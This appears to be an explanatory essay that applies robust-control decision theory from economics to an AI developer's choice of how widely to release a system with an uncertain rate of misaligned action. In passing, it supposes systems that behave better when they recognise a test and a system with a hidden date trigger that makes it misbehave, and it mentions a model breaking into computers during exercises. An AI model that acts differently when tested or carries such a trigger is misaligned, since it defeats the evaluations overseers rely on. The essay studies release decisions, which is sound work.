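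Gambles with known odds can separate the two attitudes more cleanly, and Strzalecki uses Ellsberg's urns to do this. A person who is neutral about known risks values a bet paying $100 on red from the half-and-half urn at $50. For the unknown urn, their approximating model also puts the chance of red at one half, but they do not fully trust it (θ = $100). The imagined opponent lowers that chance to 27%, so the bet is worth only about $38 to them. A bet on black is also worth about $38, because the opponent then lowers the chance of black instead. Ellsberg found this pattern of preferring the known urn for either color. A person who was only risk-averse would value bets on the two urns equally.

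So in theory the penalty form expresses something other than risk aversion, but this can't be tested from releases alone. A test would also require observing how the developer acts when it knows the odds. Even that would leave more than one explanation, because Strzalecki proves that people with these preferences behave exactly like people who trust a single probability but dislike variation more when it comes from a source with unknown odds. QuantEcon's *Risk Aversion or Mistaken Beliefs?* considers mistaken beliefs as another explanation for the same kind of distortion.

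The reason still matters to the developer because it determines what should change the decision. Insurance against losses would help a developer that dislikes gambles. Stronger evidence that the rate is 1% should lead a developer that doubted this figure to release more widely, but should make no difference to one that already accepted it.

### Doubting the weights and doubting the models

So far the developer has had one approximating model. A developer with several may be unsure how much weight to give each (ambiguity) and may also worry that all of them are wrong (misspecification). Hansen and Sargent argue that economists have often failed to separate these two doubts.

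With the two types of system weighted 90% and 10%, how widely the developer releases depends on whether it doubts only the weights or the models too. If it doubts only the weights, the opponent can tilt only those. With θ = 30, the opponent raises the worse type's weight slightly, from 10% to 10.8%, and the developer releases fully. If the developer doubts the models, the opponent can tilt the rate within each type. With the same θ, it roughly doubles both rates, from 0.5% to 1.0% and from 5.5% to 10.7%, and the developer cuts its scope to 0.44.

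The same value of θ produces such different amounts of caution because the two kinds of doubt involve different ranges of payoffs. The average payoff from full release varies between 0.75 and −1.75 across the two types, while the payoff from a single task varies between 1 and −49. Hansen and Sargent therefore give each kind of doubt its own penalty parameter. A developer with θ = 1 for the weights alone would choose a scope of 0.54. Adding θ = 30 for the models would reduce the scope to about 0.23.

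Hansen and Sargent argue that a Bayesian developer can't make the list of models long enough by adding more. A model can be slightly wrong in infinitely many ways, and any prior over all of them has to give most of them zero probability. Hansen and Sargent prefer to leave these alternatives unweighted and limit them by their distance from models the decision-maker understands.

A developer that does not know which type it has needs evidence that distinguishes the types. If it also doubts its description of each type, it needs tests in situations those descriptions don't cover, like the exercises in which Claude Mythos 5 broke into real computers. Hansen and Sargent suggest varying both penalty parameters and inspecting the resulting worst-case models. This would show a developer which doubt affects its decision most.

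### A protective belt around the list

*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) gives this distinction an axiomatic basis. It calls the models on the list *structured*, meaning that the decision-maker has a substantive reason to take each one seriously. The *unstructured* models around them are statistical devices without such backing. They form a "protective belt" against errors in the structured models, and they matter less the farther they lie from the nearest structured model.

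With relative entropy as the distance, the decision-maker works out the penalised payoff of a decision under each structured model and judges the decision by the lowest. If θ is infinite, the unstructured models drop out and the rule becomes Wald's. Wald's rule is therefore less cautious than its reputation suggests, because it describes someone who dislikes not knowing which structured model is right but does not fear that all of them are wrong.

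Suppose the developer has three behaviour models, one based on test results, one on earlier systems and one that allows for test recognition, and they imply rates of 0.8%, 1% and 1.2%. All three rates are below 2%, so under Wald's rule the developer releases fully, expecting at least 0.4 per task. But the models may share a mistake. To guard against that, a developer with θ = 30 applies the penalty to the model with the 1.2% rate and chooses a scope of 0.31. The models' agreement is a good reason for full release only if the developer is confident that at least one of them is roughly right.

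The rule depends heavily on an axiom that Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues call caution. It requires the decision-maker to choose a sure option over an uncertain one unless the uncertain one is better under every structured model, after that model's penalty. In the running example, the sure option is to release nothing, so the axiom amounts to a presumption against release. Someone who rejects that presumption can still worry about misspecification, and Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues also develop a more general criterion that allows Bayesian weights. If the developer averaged the penalised payoffs of its three models with equal weights, it would choose a scope of about 0.42 instead of 0.31.

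### Tested in one place, used in another

*You've Got to Be Efficient* (Adusumilli, 2026) describes the case closest to the developer's. Alice must approve or reject a drug for the whole United States using a trial run only in Pennsylvania. Each patient either benefits or does not, so she can hardly be wrong about the form of the data, but she may be wrong about how the trial's results relate to the whole country. More detailed statistics from Pennsylvania would not remove that doubt. Similarly, a developer can measure a behaviour very precisely under test and still not know how often it occurs in deployment.

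Alice also has no prior. Adusumilli starts with every possible prior, each combined with the trial's statistical model, and adds every distribution within a fixed relative entropy of any of these combinations. He shows that the best decision is then the ordinary worst-case decision with each loss l replaced by exp(l/λ), where λ has the same role as θ. This decision guards against the least favourable prior, and the exponential gives large losses more weight relative to small ones to allow for doubt about the trial.

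Adusumilli finds that in large samples, however much Alice fears misspecification, her best rule is to approve the drug if the estimated effect is positive. The opponent can distort the trial in either direction, and Alice counts rejecting a good drug as a loss of the same size as approving an equally bad one, so demanding stronger results would only expose her to the error of rejecting a good drug. Hansen and Sargent describe a similar case, in which a forecaster penalises errors by their square and uses a bell curve as the approximating model. The worst-case model has a larger variance but the same mean, so the forecast does not change.

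A developer that reasoned like Alice would count a forgone benefit as a loss and release fully whenever its estimate was below 2%, however much it distrusted its tests. In the running example, the developer with θ = 30 stops at 0.42 largely because it counts no loss from holding back. A developer that uses fear of misspecification to justify a narrow release therefore also needs to defend how it values the people who go without the system. But Alice's rule assumes that the distortion is equally likely to help or hurt, which would be false if systems tend to behave better when they recognise a test.

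## How much error to guard against

The developer releases the system to 42% of customers if the penalty parameter θ is 30, and to everyone if it is 71 or more. The robust rule is therefore of little use until the developer can justify choosing one value over the other. Introspection doesn't help much, because θ is the penalty per nat of relative entropy, and few people have an intuition for how large that should be. The radius η in the constraint form has the same problem.

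In *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003) suggest using data to decide how much error to guard against. Decision-makers would guard against models that fit the available data about as well as their own, and ignore any that the data would probably have exposed. Economists often assume that people know the true probabilities, reasoning that they would eventually notice any mistake. But noticing may take an endless record of observations, and real decision-makers have a short one, which many models besides their own fit about as well.

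### Telling 1% from 2%

Suppose the developer has run 100 independent tests and wants to know whether they are enough to distinguish its approximating model's 1% rate of serious misaligned action from the break-even rate of 2%. The standard method is a likelihood-ratio test, which selects the model under which the results are more probable. One incident in 100 tests has a probability of 37% if the rate is 1% and 27% if it is 2%, so the test selects the 1% model. Two incidents have probabilities of 18% and 27%, so the test selects the 2% model, as it does for any higher number.

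This test is often wrong. The developer sees two or more incidents 26% of the time if the true rate is 1%, and one or none 40% of the time if it is 2%. The average of these two error rates, 33%, is the detection-error probability. It would be 50% if the two models were identical, since the test would then do no better than a coin toss, and it approaches zero as the data make the models easier to tell apart.

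With 1,000 tests, the 2% model fits better if there are 15 or more incidents. The two error rates fall to 8% and 10%, and the detection-error probability falls to about 9%.

### From a target to a penalty parameter

Economic models are usually too complicated for this arithmetic, and the second model is not given in advance. It is the worst-case model, which depends on θ. Hansen, Sargent and Wang (2002), in *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering*, therefore use simulation:

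1. Fix a value of θ and work out the robust decision.
2. Compute the worst-case model that goes with it.
3. Simulate the approximating model many times, each time generating as many observations as the real record contains. Count how often the worst-case model fits the simulated data better. Call this share p_A.
4. Simulate the worst-case model in the same way and count how often the approximating model fits better. Call this share p_B.
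5. Average the two: p(θ) = ½(p_A + p_B).
6. Repeat with other values of θ until p(θ) reaches a target.

Lowering θ lets the opponent move farther from the approximating model, which makes the worst-case model easier to detect and lowers the detection error probability, p(θ). A target for p(θ) therefore sets the largest misspecification to guard against, given how well the data can distinguish the models. Dennis, Leitemo and Söderström (2006), in *Methods for Robust Control*, point out that p(θ) is a lower bound on the detection error probability of every model in the set, because the others are at least as hard to detect as the worst-case model.

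Dennis and colleagues applied the procedure to a central bank, using a standard model of inflation and output. They chose a target detection-error probability of 20%, ran 1,000 simulations of 200 periods each, and obtained θ = 33.3. Hansen and colleagues studied households that save against uncertain income, using 20,000 simulations for each value of θ. In one version of their model, the detection-error probability fell from 42% at θ = 40,000 to 26% at about 13,300. Anderson and colleagues used a continuous-time relative of that model with a record of 200 quarters and found a probability of 10% at a θ of about 0.07.

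These values of θ differ by a factor of more than 500,000, although the detection-error probabilities all lie between 10% and 42%. A detection-error probability has the same meaning in every problem, but the size of θ depends on the units of the payoff and the details of the model, so a value of θ from one problem does not carry over to another.

Economists also calibrate in reverse. In *Robustness and Exchange Rate Volatility*, Djeutem and Kasa asked whether doubt about the model could explain why exchange rates move so much more than money supplies and incomes seem to justify. For each of six currencies, they picked the θ that reproduced the observed volatility and then checked whether that much doubt was reasonable. The detection-error probabilities were between 7.5% and 13% with 150 quarters of data, and between 10% and 15% with 100 quarters. Djeutem and Kasa think the shorter record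 may be fairer, since traders did not have the full one when they were setting prices.

The check can also limit how much researchers attribute to doubt. US investors have earned about 0.25 of extra return per unit of risk each quarter, which is more than ordinary risk aversion easily explains. Anderson and colleagues found that doubt with a detection-error probability of 10% could contribute about 0.18. For doubt to contribute 0.30, investors would have to fear a model that 200 quarters of data would expose more than 98% of the time. They concluded that doubt could explain a substantial part of the extra return but not all of it.

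### How quickly error falls with more tests

The statistician Herman Chernoff published a bound in 1952 that links detection error to sample size without simulation. For any possible set of results d, the likelihood-ratio test picks the model that makes d more probable, so it errs when the other model is true. The average error is therefore half the sum, over all possible results, of the smaller of the two probabilities f(d) and g(d). The smaller of two numbers is never larger than their geometric mean, so

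average error ≤ ½ Σ √(f(d)g(d)).

With n independent tests and rates of p and q, the sum becomes a power:

average error ≤ ½ [√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))]ⁿ.

For rates of 1% and 2%, the expression in brackets is about 0.99913, so the bound is roughly ½exp(−0.00087n). The bound halves with about every 800 additional tests.

Chernoff's general version uses f(d)^(1−α)g(d)^α, with α chosen between 0 and 1 to give the tightest bound. Anderson and colleagues extended it to economic models in which each period depends on the last. They also showed that in models driven by continuous random shocks, the tightest bound declines at a rate of a quarter of the relative entropy per period. The release example comes close to this, since a quarter of 0.0039 nats is about 0.00098. Limiting the opponent by relative entropy is therefore nearly the same as limiting it by how soon it could be detected from data.

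The bound is safe, but it is well above the actual error. With 100 tests, the bound is 46% and the actual error is 33%; with 1,000 tests, they are 21% and 9%. A developer that relied on the bound alone would think it needed about 1,850 tests to reduce the error to 10%, when fewer than 1,000 are enough. Anderson and colleagues found a similar gap in their economic models, where the bound was 22% and the actual error was 10%.

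### The release decision after testing

The developer can now form its set of rates by keeping every rate whose detection-error probability against 1% is at least 10%. Suppose the estimate stays at 1% no matter how many tests the developer runs.

| Independent tests | Chance of confusing 1% with 2% | Highest rate in the set | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | just under 5% | no release |
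| 300 | 23% | about 3% | no release |
| 1,000 | 9% | 1.96% | full release |
| 3,000 | about 1% | about 1.5% | full release |

After 100 tests, the set reaches almost to 5%, the top of the developer's starting range, so the robust rule leads to refusal. After 1,000 tests, the set no longer includes the break-even rate, so the same rule leads to full release, with a worst-case payoff of about 0.02 per task. The central estimate is the same in both cases, so a developer using the best-estimate rule would have released everything each time.

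These calculations use the constraint form because the published procedure for choosing θ does not work here. In the penalty form, every θ below 71 gives a worst-case rate of 2% and so, after 100 tests, a detection-error probability of 33%. Above 71, the worst-case rate falls towards 1% and the probability rises towards 50%, so no value of θ gives a probability of 10%. Even a developer with θ = 1, who would release to only 1.4% of customers, could claim that 100 tests would not have exposed the error it guards against.

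### Treating false alarms and misses differently

Averaging the two error rates gives both errors equal weight, even if one does more harm. A developer that mistakes a 1% rate for 5% gives up a gain of 0.5 per task, while one that mistakes 5% for 1% loses 1.5 per task. After 1,000 tests, the developer could suspect a 2% rate if it saw 13 or more incidents, instead of 15 or more. It would then miss the problem only 4% of the time when the rate is 2%, but would raise a false alarm 21% of the time when the rate is 1%.

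Balter and Pelsser (2015), in *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing*, keep the two errors separate. The decision-maker sets a false-alarm rate α, which is the chance of rejecting the approximating model when it is true, and a miss rate β, which is the chance of overlooking the alternative when that is true. An alternative belongs in the set if a test with false-alarm rate α would miss it at least a share β of the time. For continuous random shocks observed over T periods, the radius of the set is

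k = [Φ⁻¹(1 − β) − Φ⁻¹(α)] / √T,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, and k is the largest shift in the mean of the shocks, in standard deviations per period. The common choices of 5% for α and 20% for β give k = 2.48/√T. Had the tester balanced the two errors, each would be about 11%, so this convention is close to a detection-error target of 10%.

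The radius for the whole record is 3.08 nats of relative entropy, whatever the value of T. That is 0.031 nats per test over 100 tests and 0.0031 over 1,000. In the constraint form, the developer refuses when the radius per test is above 0.0039 nats and releases fully when it is below, so it again refuses after 100 tests and releases after 1,000. The formula is only approximate for counts of rare incidents. With stricter error rates of 1% and 10%, the radius would be about 6.5 nats, or 0.0065 per test over 1,000 tests, so the developer would still refuse.

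### Choosing the target

There is no statistical reason to prefer a target of 10% to one of 5% or 20%. A developer with a 5% target would need about 1,600 tests before releasing the system, while one with a 10% target would need fewer than 1,000. The length of the record can matter just as much. Balter and Pelsser's T is the time for which an investor expects a model to hold, not the length of past data. In one of their examples, an investor who trusts the model borrows to put 156% of their wealth into shares. One who expects it to hold for 200 years puts in 47%, and one who expects it to hold for 100 years puts in about 1%.

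The test is also easier than a real investigation, because it compares two named models, while someone studying real data would have to consider many alternatives at once. Hansen and colleagues note that a larger family of alternatives might make detection harder, in which case the calculated error is too low. A developer whose break-even rate drops out of the set at 9%, just below its target, should therefore not rely heavily on the difference.

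Even so, a target is easier to defend than a value of θ. A developer can fix it before seeing any results and apply it to every system, as scientists do with significance levels. The choice of target also makes no difference to many decisions. After 100 tests, the developer refuses at any target below 33%, and after 3,000 it releases at any target above about 1%. For numbers of tests in between, it could publish the detection-error probability of the break-even rate and let outsiders apply their own targets.

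### Hard to detect is not the same as plausible

A detection-error probability is the expected error of someone who began by thinking the two models being compared were equally likely, an assumption that nothing in the data supports. It is easy to mistake this number for the chance that the worst-case model is true. Djeutem and Kasa make this mistake in their introduction, where they write of traders guarding against models with a "10-20% chance of being the true data-generating process", though a later footnote gives the correct reading.

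Suppose the developer had given the 2% rate only a 5% probability before testing, and the 1% rate 95%. One incident in 100 tests would lower the 5% to less than 4%, yet the detection-error probability would still be 33%. In a more extreme case, a system might behave well until a certain date next year and then misbehave on every task. No test run today could distinguish this model from one without the change, so its detection-error probability is 50% and it passes any target, however far-fetched the model is.

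Anderson and colleagues concede that their detection problem is "too simple", but they use it only to limit how much fear is reasonable. On this reading, the test gives a reason to drop models that the data would have revealed if they were true, but any model that remains still needs some argument in its favour. For nearby rates this is easy, since one incident in 100 tests is weak evidence against a rate of 2%. For the date-triggered system, the developer would need to explain why training might have produced it. A developer that could put a probability on every remaining model could use the Bayesian rule instead. Calibration does not answer the wider objection that worst-case reasoning can let the least likely of these models dominate the decision.

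### A different decision has a different worst case

The opponent responds to the developer's choice, so changing the decision problem can change which model the developer tests against. Hansen and colleagues compared households that see the lasting and temporary parts of their income separately with households that see only the total. At a θ of about 13,300, the detection-error probability was 26% for the first group and 15% for the second, because the opponent had more ways to mislead households that had to guess how much of their income would last.

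The same target can also increase losses by very different amounts. In the application by Dennis and colleagues, a 20% target led to θ = 33.3 if the central bank observed the latest shocks before acting, and 20.9 if it acted before observing them. If the bank's original model was right, guarding against error raised its loss by 49% in the first case and 2% in the second.

Balter and Pelsser object to this order and fix their set before looking at any decision. Their approach makes it easier to compare how cautious different decision-makers are, since everyone with the same error rates and horizon gets the same set. But a worst case tailored to the decision shows where that decision is fragile. The saver in Anderson and colleagues' model already has a good plan for temporary changes in income, so the worst-case model concentrates the errors in the lasting part of income. A developer would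 likewise want to know which errors threaten its release plan.

Anderson and colleagues accept that θ will vary from one problem to the next, and argue that it should if it represents doubt about a model, because some models are easier to check than others. If θ represented a dislike of gambles, it would presumably be a fixed trait of the person. QuantEcon describes how Barillas, Hansen and Sargent used detection-error probabilities in a similar way when they reinterpreted extreme risk aversion as doubt.

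In the constraint form of the release decision, the order makes no difference, because the highest rate in the set is the worst one for every scope. In the penalty form, a developer could avoid the breakdown by always testing against the worst-case model for full release, whatever scope it chooses. With a 10% target, θ would then be about 30 after 100 tests, which gives a scope of 0.43, and about 73 after 1,000 tests, which gives full release. This departs from the published procedure, and the developer would have to justify using full release as the plan to test against, but it lets the scope grow with the evidence instead of jumping from 0 to 1.

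### Which tests count

The decision-maker in Anderson and colleagues' work does not try to learn which model is right, because the data would arrive too slowly to be worth waiting for. That is reasonable for a central bank, which gets new data each quarter. A developer may be able to run another 900 tests in a few days, which would be more useful than arguing about θ.

The extra tests help only if their results would differ under the two models. Djeutem and Kasa report that Lewis and Whiteman asked whether investors' doubt could explain the volatility of share prices. When Lewis and Whiteman tested the models against dividends alone, the explanation required investors to fear models that could easily have been ruled out with that data, but the required doubt looked reasonable when they used dividends and prices together.

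If a developer's 1,000 tests consist of 100 situations, each reworded ten times, and the system acts the same way in every rewording, they provide only as much information as 100 tests. The detection-error probability is then 33% instead of 9%, and the developer should refuse to release a system it would otherwise have released.

Missing coverage is worse, because more tests of the same kind cannot make up for it. Suppose the tests represent nine-tenths of the system's future work and establish beyond doubt that the rate there is 1%. If the rate in the remaining tenth were 11%, the overall rate would be

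0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%,

which is the break-even rate. No number of tests on the first nine-tenths could rule this out. The developer would have to test the remaining tenth or exclude it from the release. If the tests covered 99% of the work instead, the overall rate would be at most 1.99% even if the system misbehaved on every task in the remaining 1%, and full release would still just pay. This reasoning assumes that the system behaves the same way in a test as it does in the work the test represents, which is a separate question about alignment tests.

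## Whether guarding against error means doing less

Guarding against error sometimes means doing more. When economists first worked out robust rules for setting interest rates, around 2000, they found that under most of them the central bank acted more strongly than under the best-estimate rule. In Brainard's result, by contrast, the central bank acts less strongly when it is unsure of its own influence. The release examples so far also fit the cautious pattern, since in each one a developer that guarded against error released the system no more widely than one that trusted its estimate.

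### Robust rules that call for more

An interest-rate rule specifies how many percentage points a central bank raises its rate for each point that inflation is above target, and for each percent that output is above the level the economy can sustain (a difference called the output gap). In the best-known rule, which John Taylor proposed in 1993, these numbers are 1.5 and 0.5. Economists call a rule more aggressive if the numbers are larger.

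One of the first comparisons is Sargent's 1999 comment on Laurence Ball's *Policy Rules for Open Economies*. Ball had worked out the best policy rule for a small open economy, assuming his model was true. Sargent recalculated it for a central bank that increasingly feared the model was wrong. The rule's response to inflation rose from 0.82 to 2.08, and its response to output rose from 1.04 to 1.55. Ball's model treats shocks in different periods as unrelated, but Sargent imagined an opponent who could arrange them in damaging patterns, such as a long run of bad periods. He concluded that this kind of caution does not translate into "doing less".

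Onatski and Stock (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model*, used a two-equation model of the US economy. The interest-rate rule based on the best estimate had coefficients of 2.71 on inflation and 1.58 on the output gap. Guarding against almost any error in the equations or the shocks raised these to 6.42 and 2.75. Onatski and Stock explain that the worst case for the central bank is an economy that is unstable on its own and hardly reacts to interest rates, because only a very strong response could then control inflation. If the original model is right, that response makes the economy more volatile than the best-estimate rule would.

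Unlike these two models, the one in *Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution?* (Giannoni 2002) assumes that people look ahead. The central bank in the model knows only a range for how strongly spending reacts to interest rates and for how quickly prices adjust. With Giannoni's estimates, the worst case combines the strongest reaction with the fastest adjustment, because outside shocks then move output and inflation the most. This combination also makes the bank's actions more powerful. But the bank offsets only part of each shock, because it tries to avoid large swings in interest rates, so the extra damage outweighs the extra power. Giannoni's formulas imply that, for a given movement in output, the bank moves the interest rate about twice as far in the worst case as it would at his central estimates.

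### Which errors the bank fears

These results deepened the puzzle of why central banks generally respond less strongly than best-estimate rules recommend. Some economists had hoped that uncertainty would explain it. Tetlow and von zur Muehlen (2000), in *Robust Monetary Policy with Misspecified Models*, found that only some kinds of error could. In their model of the US economy, guarding against errors of an unspecified kind, or against one-time shifts in parameters, made the rule more aggressive. Guarding against errors about how effects play out over time made it less aggressive and brought it close to the rule that described actual policy.

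Onatski and Stock also found that the extra aggressiveness shrank as they specified more precisely what could be wrong. When they allowed for errors in the equations but not in the shocks, the responses fell to 3.2 and 2.3. When they also assumed that errors in the equations were constant over time, the response to inflation fell below that of the best-estimate rule.

Onatski and Williams (2003), in *Modeling Model Uncertainty*, used the same US model with a slightly different measure of loss, and estimated from data how large each kind of error could plausibly be. With these estimates, the robust rule was almost the same as the best-estimate rule. The most damaging errors involved very slow movements in the economy. In the model, a period of excess output causes a lasting rise in inflation, and the size of that rise is hard to estimate from the data. A central bank that guards against a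 large rise has to react strongly before inflation drifts out of control. When they counted only errors at business-cycle frequencies (cycles of one and a half to eight years), the robust rule was the same as Taylor's.

| Calculation | Errors guarded against | Response to inflation | Response to output gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sargent on Ball's model | Patterns in the shocks | 0.82 → 2.08 | 1.04 → 1.55 |
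| Onatski and Stock | Almost any | 2.71 → 6.42 | 1.58 → 2.75 |
| Onatski and Stock | Errors in the equations only | 2.71 → 3.2 | 1.58 → 2.3 |
| Onatski and Williams | Plausible errors at all frequencies | 2.1 → 2.0 | 1.2 → 1.0 |
| Onatski and Williams | Plausible errors over the business cycle | 2.1 → 1.5 | 1.2 → 0.5 |

*Each arrow runs from the best-estimate rule to the robust rule.*

Onatski and Williams say they leave out slow errors because the model was built to explain short-run fluctuations. That is a reason to distrust the model's long-run implications, but it does not show that slow errors are harmless. A central bank worried about another decade like the 1970s could reasonably prefer the more aggressive rule.

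They also show that a rule can be robust to one kind of error and fragile to another. They calculated an "extremely robust" rule that guards against shocks of any pattern, but it made the economy unstable when they changed the model's parameters by amounts well within the statistical uncertainty about them. A version of Taylor's rule kept the economy stable under considerably larger changes. The calculation behind the extremely robust rule treated errors as outside shocks, unrelated to what the bank does, so it did not account for Brainard's point that a stronger response magnifies any error about that response's effect.

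Tetlow and von zur Muehlen (2003), in *Avoiding Nash Inflation*, give an example in which guarding against error in the wrong way is worse than not guarding against it at all. In their model, a central bank keeps re-estimating the trade-off between inflation and unemployment and trying to exploit it. When the bank acts on its best estimate, inflation repeatedly climbs towards 5%, then falls back to near zero when the trade-off seems to have vanished. Guarding against errors of an unspecified kind makes these cycles worse, but guarding against errors in the parameters that are actually drifting can prevent them.

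Economists have also disagreed about how to calculate robust rules. Dennis (2006), in *Robust Control with Commitment*, found a mistake in a method that Hansen and Sargent had published for central banks that make binding promises about future policy. In a standard model, the faulty method implied that a robust bank should react aggressively when firms raise their profit margins, while the corrected method implied a weaker reaction than the best-estimate rule's. Hansen and Sargent then revised their formulation, and in the revised version fear of misspecification did not change policy in that model, because the bank's promises already protected the economy from the errors it feared. Dennis concludes that robust policy generally reacts less strongly, though in one of his cases the robust bank's first interest rate cut was larger than the ordinary bank's. Joseph Pearlman and colleagues (2019)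 found that a rule designed to work across several models of the economy, weighted by how well each one forecasts, was more aggressive than the rules designed for each model alone.

### When the action might backfire

Barlevy shows why the results differ by reworking Brainard's problem without probabilities. Suppose a shock pushes inflation 1 point above target, and each unit of the central bank's response r lowers it by 1 + e points. The bank knows only that the error e lies between a negative number L and a positive number H. Inflation then misses its target by 1 − (1 + e)r points, and the loss is the square of that miss.

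For any response, the worst error is at one end of the range. If one end is worse than the other, the bank can reduce its worst loss by adjusting r until the two are equally bad. The policy then falls short at one end by as much as it overshoots at the other:

1 − (1 + L)r = (1 + H)r − 1,

which gives

r = 1 / (1 + (L + H)/2).

If the range is symmetric, L and H cancel and the bank responds with strength 1, as it would without uncertainty. If the error runs from −0.2 to 0.8, the bank mainly fears that its policy is too powerful and cuts its response to 0.77. If the error runs from −0.8 to 0.2, it mainly fears that its policy is too weak and raises its response to 1.43. Barlevy adds that if the bank bases its range on past data, the range will be lopsided only if errors are harder to detect in one direction than in the other.

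The formula holds only while the bank is sure that its policy works in the right direction. If L is below −1, the policy might make inflation worse, and the robust response is zero. The change is abrupt. With errors of up to 0.99 in either direction, a response of 1 has a worst-case loss of 0.98, slightly better than the loss of 1 from doing nothing, so the bank acts at full strength. With errors of up to 1.01, the worst-case loss from the same response is 1.02, and the bank does nothing. (At exactly 1, every response from 0 to 1 has the same worst case.)

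Doing nothing improves the bank's worst case by about 2%, but if the policy works as estimated, it lets through a shock that the bank could have removed entirely. Barlevy writes that the approach has "a certain tail-wagging-the-dog aspect" in such cases. A Bayesian who thought every error in the range equally likely would respond with a strength of about 0.75 on either side of the line.

The robust release decision jumps at the break-even rate for the same reason. Releasing the system might help or harm, while holding it back has been the safe option.

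### When errors last

Barlevy's next example shows how guarding against error can call for more action. The central bank now knows exactly how strong its policy is, but not how long shocks last. Each period's shock is *ρ* times the previous one plus a new random part. The bank has to act before it sees the new part, so it responds with *a* times the previous shock. If it knew *ρ*, it would set *a* equal to *ρ*.

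Suppose it knows only that ρ is between 0.2 and 0.8. The midpoint, 0.5, might seem the obvious choice, since the bank could then be wrong by at most 0.3 either way. But the two errors are not equally costly. The extra loss per period, measured in units of the variance of the new random part, is

(ρ − a)² / (1 − ρ²).

The denominator is smaller when ρ is high because persistent shocks build up, which increases the loss from a given mistake by the bank. With a = 0.5, the extra loss is 0.25 if ρ is 0.8 and 0.09 if ρ is 0.2. The robust bank therefore raises its response to about 0.57, where the extra loss is 0.14 for both values of ρ.

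This response is stronger because underestimating a persistent shock does more harm than overestimating a brief one, not because of pessimism. A Bayesian who thought 0.2 and 0.8 equally likely would choose an even stronger response, about 0.64, for the same reason.

When a released system takes a seriously misaligned action, its developer may not know whether the incident is isolated or comes from a flaw that will keep causing incidents. If leaving such a flaw in place would do much more harm than interrupting the system unnecessarily, guarding against error means reacting more strongly to the first incident, for example by withdrawing the system sooner.

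The same decision can be cautious about one goal and aggressive about another. In Barlevy's simplified version of Giannoni's model, the bank cares about inflation and output, and is unsure how much output it must give up to bring inflation down. Suppose it cares equally about both, and its best estimate is that cutting inflation by one point lowers output by one point. Acting on that estimate, it removes half of an inflation shock. If output might fall by as much as two points instead, a bank that guards against this worst case removes only a fifth of the shock. It does less to reduce inflation and more to protect output.

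### When holding back can also do harm

The robust rule has favoured holding the system back only because doing so cost little or nothing. Now suppose that each task the developer withholds causes a loss of c, beyond the forgone benefit of 1, and that c may be large. The payoff is then

x(1 − 50p) − (1 − x)c.

If the rate p could be as high as 5% and the loss c from withholding could be as high as 2, the worst payoff is −1.5 for full release and −2 for no release. Under the robust rule, the developer should now release everything, although nothing about the system has changed. When c is 2, the break-even rate is 6%, which is higher than every rate the developer considers possible.

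This decision is as abrupt as Barlevy's. The developer releases nothing if the largest possible loss from withholding is 1.4 and everything if it is 1.6. A Bayesian would also consider how likely that loss is. If the Bayesian assigns a 60% probability to a rate of 1% and 40% to a rate of 5%, full release has an expected payoff of −0.3. If the loss from withholding is either 2 or 0, independently of the rate, the Bayesian releases the system only if the probability of losing 2 is above 15%.

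The calculation for the robust rule combines both worst cases, but they may not be able to happen together. For example, withholding may do harm only if the system is good. Suppose that either the rate is 5% and withholding loses nothing, or the rate is 1% and withholding loses 2. Full release then loses 1.5 in the first case. Releasing to half the customers loses 0.75 in either case, which is the best the developer can guarantee. Partial release is a hedge here, unlike when withholding was safe, because either extreme could now be a mistake.

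The harm from withholding a system may also be concentrated in a few uses. If withholding causes a loss of up to 2 on a tenth of the tasks and none on the rest, a developer following the robust rule would release the system for that tenth only. Anthropic does roughly this by giving cybersecurity and biomedical organisations separate access to Claude Mythos 5.2. Without such access, attackers could find software flaws before defenders do and patients could wait longer for a treatment, harms that a slower release of a general assistant would not cause.

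### How large the cost of delay might be

A developer might also argue that if it holds back, a less careful competitor will serve the same customers. If the competitor took over every task with a system whose rate of serious misaligned action was 6%, the loss would be 2 per task, since 1 − 50 × 0.06 = −2. If it took over only half the tasks and the rest went undone, the loss would average 1 per task, and the robust developer would hold back after all. The decision therefore depends on how good the competitor's system is and how many customers would switch to it, and the developer can't learn either by testing its own system.

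Critics can add that this argument is partly self-fulfilling. Suppose two developers each fear that the other would take their customers with a system that has a 6% rate. Both release, and each accepts a worst case of −1.5 per task. If both had held back, and nobody else had released a system instead, each would have had a payoff of 0. The loss from withholding then exists only because each expects the other to release, and an agreement between them could remove it.

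The benefits of release are also uncertain. People may lose three months of benefit from a three-month delay, or they may lose very little if they have other tools. The delay may also allow the developer to fix a flaw that would have cancelled the benefit. But a developer that never releases a system learns less about how it behaves in real use, and some delays do lasting harm.

A developer also earns money from release, so it has a reason to overstate the losses from delay, while a critic who bears none of those losses has a reason to overlook them. Either side can change the decision by proposing a more extreme possibility, because the robust rule depends on the largest loss in each range. The developer should therefore hold claims about c to the same standard as claims about p. If it excludes a misalignment rate of 5% because its tests would probably have revealed it, it should also exclude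 a value of 2 for c if the effects of earlier delays make that figure implausible.

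## Is worst-case reasoning too pessimistic?

Under the robust rule, a developer may hold back a system because of a rate of misaligned action that hardly anyone at the company believes is the true one. Svensson (2000), in *Robust Control Made Simple*, raises this objection about central banks. Someone who assigned probabilities to the models might find those at the edge of the set extremely improbable, yet "highly unlikely models can come to dominate the outcome of robust control". If the developer thinks there is a 99% chance that the rate is 1% and a 1% chance that it is 5%, holding the system back gives up an expected payoff of 0.48 per task.

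Barlevy replies that economists turned to robust rules because policymakers could not assign probabilities to their models, and without probabilities nobody can call the worst case unlikely. He illustrates this with a 1956 puzzle by the mathematician Richard Bellman. A hiker walks a mile into a forest, directly away from a long straight road, naps, and wakes unable to see the road or remember its direction. Walking a mile in any direction and then circling the napping spot at that distance is sure to reach the road within about 7.3 miles. A path that Isbell worked out a year later lowers that limit to about 6.4 miles. The hiker could instead assume that every direction is equally likely and minimise the average distance, but nothing in the puzzle supports that assumption.

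Barlevy adds that a robust decision is often good in many situations besides the worst one. In the running example, holding the system back is the best choice at every rate above 2%, which covers three-fifths of the range from 0 to 5%.

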